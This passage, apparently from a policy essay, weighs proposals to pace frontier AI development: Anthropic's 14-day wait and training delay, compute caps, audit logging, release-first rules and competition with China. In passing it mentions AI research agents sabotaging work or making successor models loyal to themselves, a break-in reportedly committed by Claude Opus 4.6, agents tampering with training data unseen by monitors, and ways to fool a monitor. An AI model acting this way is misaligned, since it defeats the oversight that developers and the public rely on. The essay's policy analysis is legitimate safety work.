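Even 126 days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might add. Gould and Bostock give the same reason as in the invented example, which is that research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest. Häggström was much harsher about Anthropic's 14 days. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was now offering to slow down to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between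 the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

Lifland was more positive. He called Anthropic's commitment "non-negligible" and saw some value in practicing the technique, but he wanted the legal wait to be longer than 90 days. He also disagrees with Amodei, who considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which a wait of a few months could not provide.

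A limit on computing power might slow progress more than a waiting period would. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a company limited to using 15% of its computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 would reach the period of explosive progress about a year later than it otherwise would. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) considered such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

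A wait also has benefits that a count of days doesn't measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that a long wait would delay the point at which AI systems doing research could sabotage it or make the next model loyal to themselves. Staff would also have more time to find a model's faults before it worked on its successor. Two weeks is not much time for this, since Anthropic took until August to find a break-in Claude Opus 4.6 committed in January.

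### The six-week training delay

On the day it announced the 14-day wait, Anthropic also announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

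Lifland estimates that this measure would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Six weeks can shrink to a few days because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the large training run can use whatever the researchers have learned since November once it starts.

This figure is separate from the estimates for the 14-day wait. The training delay holds up only one large run. If Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait up for years, it has a larger estimated effect despite being shorter, because it would apply to every new frontier model.

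### What counts as capabilities research

A waiting period needs a boundary between research that must wait and work that can start immediately. Dean and Larsen (2026) define the restricted research broadly in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a longer version of the same proposal. They include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and any internal use of AI that supports these activities. They admit that this research is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as the permitted work can't make a company's models much more capable.

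A broad definition causes problems for safety research, which may need the newest model. Researchers who study deception want to study the model most capable of it, and they could also use that model to help with their experiments. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, work on better ways to train models to follow instructions would have to wait, because it makes models more useful as well as safer. Brinton's rule could be stricter still, because its wording covers all internal research and makes no exception for safety.

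The best compromise is probably to let staff test a new model from the first day, and to let them use it for safety research if they publish the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest a similar publication requirement for a different rule, one that would make companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Companies would publish all the code and outputs from that work, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research, since its competitors could read it. The exceptions would have to cover work that could help an attacker, such as finding ways to fool a monitor.

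Companies and regulators also have to decide which models the rule covers. If it applies only to a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could avoid it by making ten small updates, none significant by itself. One version of elifland and romeo's rule would prevent this by letting a company use only AI that was no more capable than what it had trained a set number of months earlier. This version would need a reliable measure of capability, and companies would have a new reason to make their models score badly on it.

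The starting date is also debatable. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but late snapshots of the model are useful before training ends. Unless the rule covers those snapshots, researchers could use one until the final version is ready, then switch to an older model for two weeks.

### How anyone would check

Dean and Larsen designed a system for checking limits on computing power and think it could also verify waiting periods. It has four steps:

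1. The company logs all its computing work. For internal use of a model, the log records who used it, which model it was, how much text it processed and which research jobs it launched. In most cases it also keeps the transcript.
2. Software and people sort the work into capabilities research and everything else.
3. The company publishes a summary, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research.
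4. An outside auditor verifies the summary.

Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error around 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. They still worry about dishonest executives, work done on computers outside the system, mislabeled research, and employees who break the rules without their managers knowing. They want companies to report through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and then moving to financial disclosures or a new law.

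An error of 6% would be tolerable for a limit on computing but could be too much for a waiting period. If a company says it used 15% of its computing on capabilities and the truth is 16%, the limit has still worked almost as intended. During a waiting period, however, a researcher could ask the new model which of 50 planned experiments was most promising and then give the answer to the old model. This would use almost no computing power, but it might provide much of the new model's benefit because models have become so good at choosing experiments.

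Still, auditors can check a waiting period by searching the logs for any use of the model before the permitted date, and an embedded evaluator could ask researchers about anything suspicious. These checks should make it hard for a company to run hundreds of agents on a forbidden model for weeks, even if they can't stop someone from occasionally asking it a question.

### Models that are too dangerous to release

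Release-first rules have benefits that a simple waiting period lacks. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react. Public access also spreads power more widely and gives outside safety researchers better models to study and use. Patel makes a similar case. Brinton acknowledges that his rule would not slow progress enough by itself, so transparency is the better reason to adopt it.

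One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should not trust it to build its successor. He compares using such a model internally to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He also argues that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build the next one.

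Patel's argument works well for monitoring, since software that can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon is unlikely to catch a group of agents tampering with training data. It works less well for misuse, because an obedient model might be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and very dangerous with millions of customers. His rule could therefore delay research for months because of a danger that has little to do with it.

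Filters reduce the danger of misuse but make it harder to say what counts as a release. *Model access for third parties* lists several ways outsiders can end up with worse access than staff. A company may never release a model, release it late, or restrict the public version with refusals and other limits. Release-first rules address the first two but could make the third more common. A company might comply by releasing a version that turned away most difficult requests, as Fable 5 did on one debugging benchmark. Patel would let the public version refuse frontier AI research, which would prevent the public from testing the ability that matters most for building a successor. Giving vetted outside researchers a less restricted version during the 90 days would help.

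Release also makes copying easier. Competitors could spend 90 days distilling a model before its developer could use it for research. A filter that blocks questions about AI research would not stop them from copying the model's general coding ability. Limits on heavy use would help, but a released model would still be harder to protect than an internal one.

### The temptation to release too early

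Anthropic's current pause on general release shows how strong the pressure could become. Under Patel's rule or Brinton's, the pause would also stop the company from using its new frontier models to develop others. Patel wants the company's caution about customers to extend to its own research in this way. But each week of delay would also harm the company more, which would give managers a new reason to decide that the filters were good enough.

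Patel's reply that companies should take the time to make their models safe doesn't remove this temptation. A release-first rule would need somebody outside the company to decide whether a model was ready for the public. Amodei proposes legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block both releases and internal use if the risk is unacceptable. Combining that power with a release-first rule would make a rushed release less likely, though Lifland expects judgments about risk to be disputed because the science of assessing it is so immature.

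### Whether other countries would catch up

A wait imposed by American law would not bind Chinese companies, which are close behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match earlier scores of the leading proprietary ones. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lead is longer in some areas, such as hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months. The best open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

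In the invented example, a 90-day wait would shorten the lead by nine days per cycle, so a 93-day lead would last about ten cycles, or two and a half years. Gould and Bostock's estimate is more worrying, because a 126-day delay to superintelligence is longer than the whole lead. Both comparisons assume that Chinese companies would continue at their present speed.

Slowing American companies might not let Chinese ones catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that it would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the American lead depends less on a few months of research than on having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more automated researchers and more experiments at once. Mowshowitz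 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz also supports three bills on chips.

The American nine-to-one advantage in chips is less secure than it looks. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't, or if export controls on chips failed. If four American companies split the country's chips equally and China put all of its chips into one project, each company would have only a little over twice as much computing power as that project.

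Foreign competition is a stronger objection to release-first rules than to a simple wait. A wait keeps the newest model out of the developer's capabilities research but doesn't require giving anyone else access to it. Patel's rule would give foreign users at least 90 days with a version of the model before its developer could use it to build the next one. To address this, he would let that version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so the rule would depend heavily on how well such filters work against a determined foreign company.
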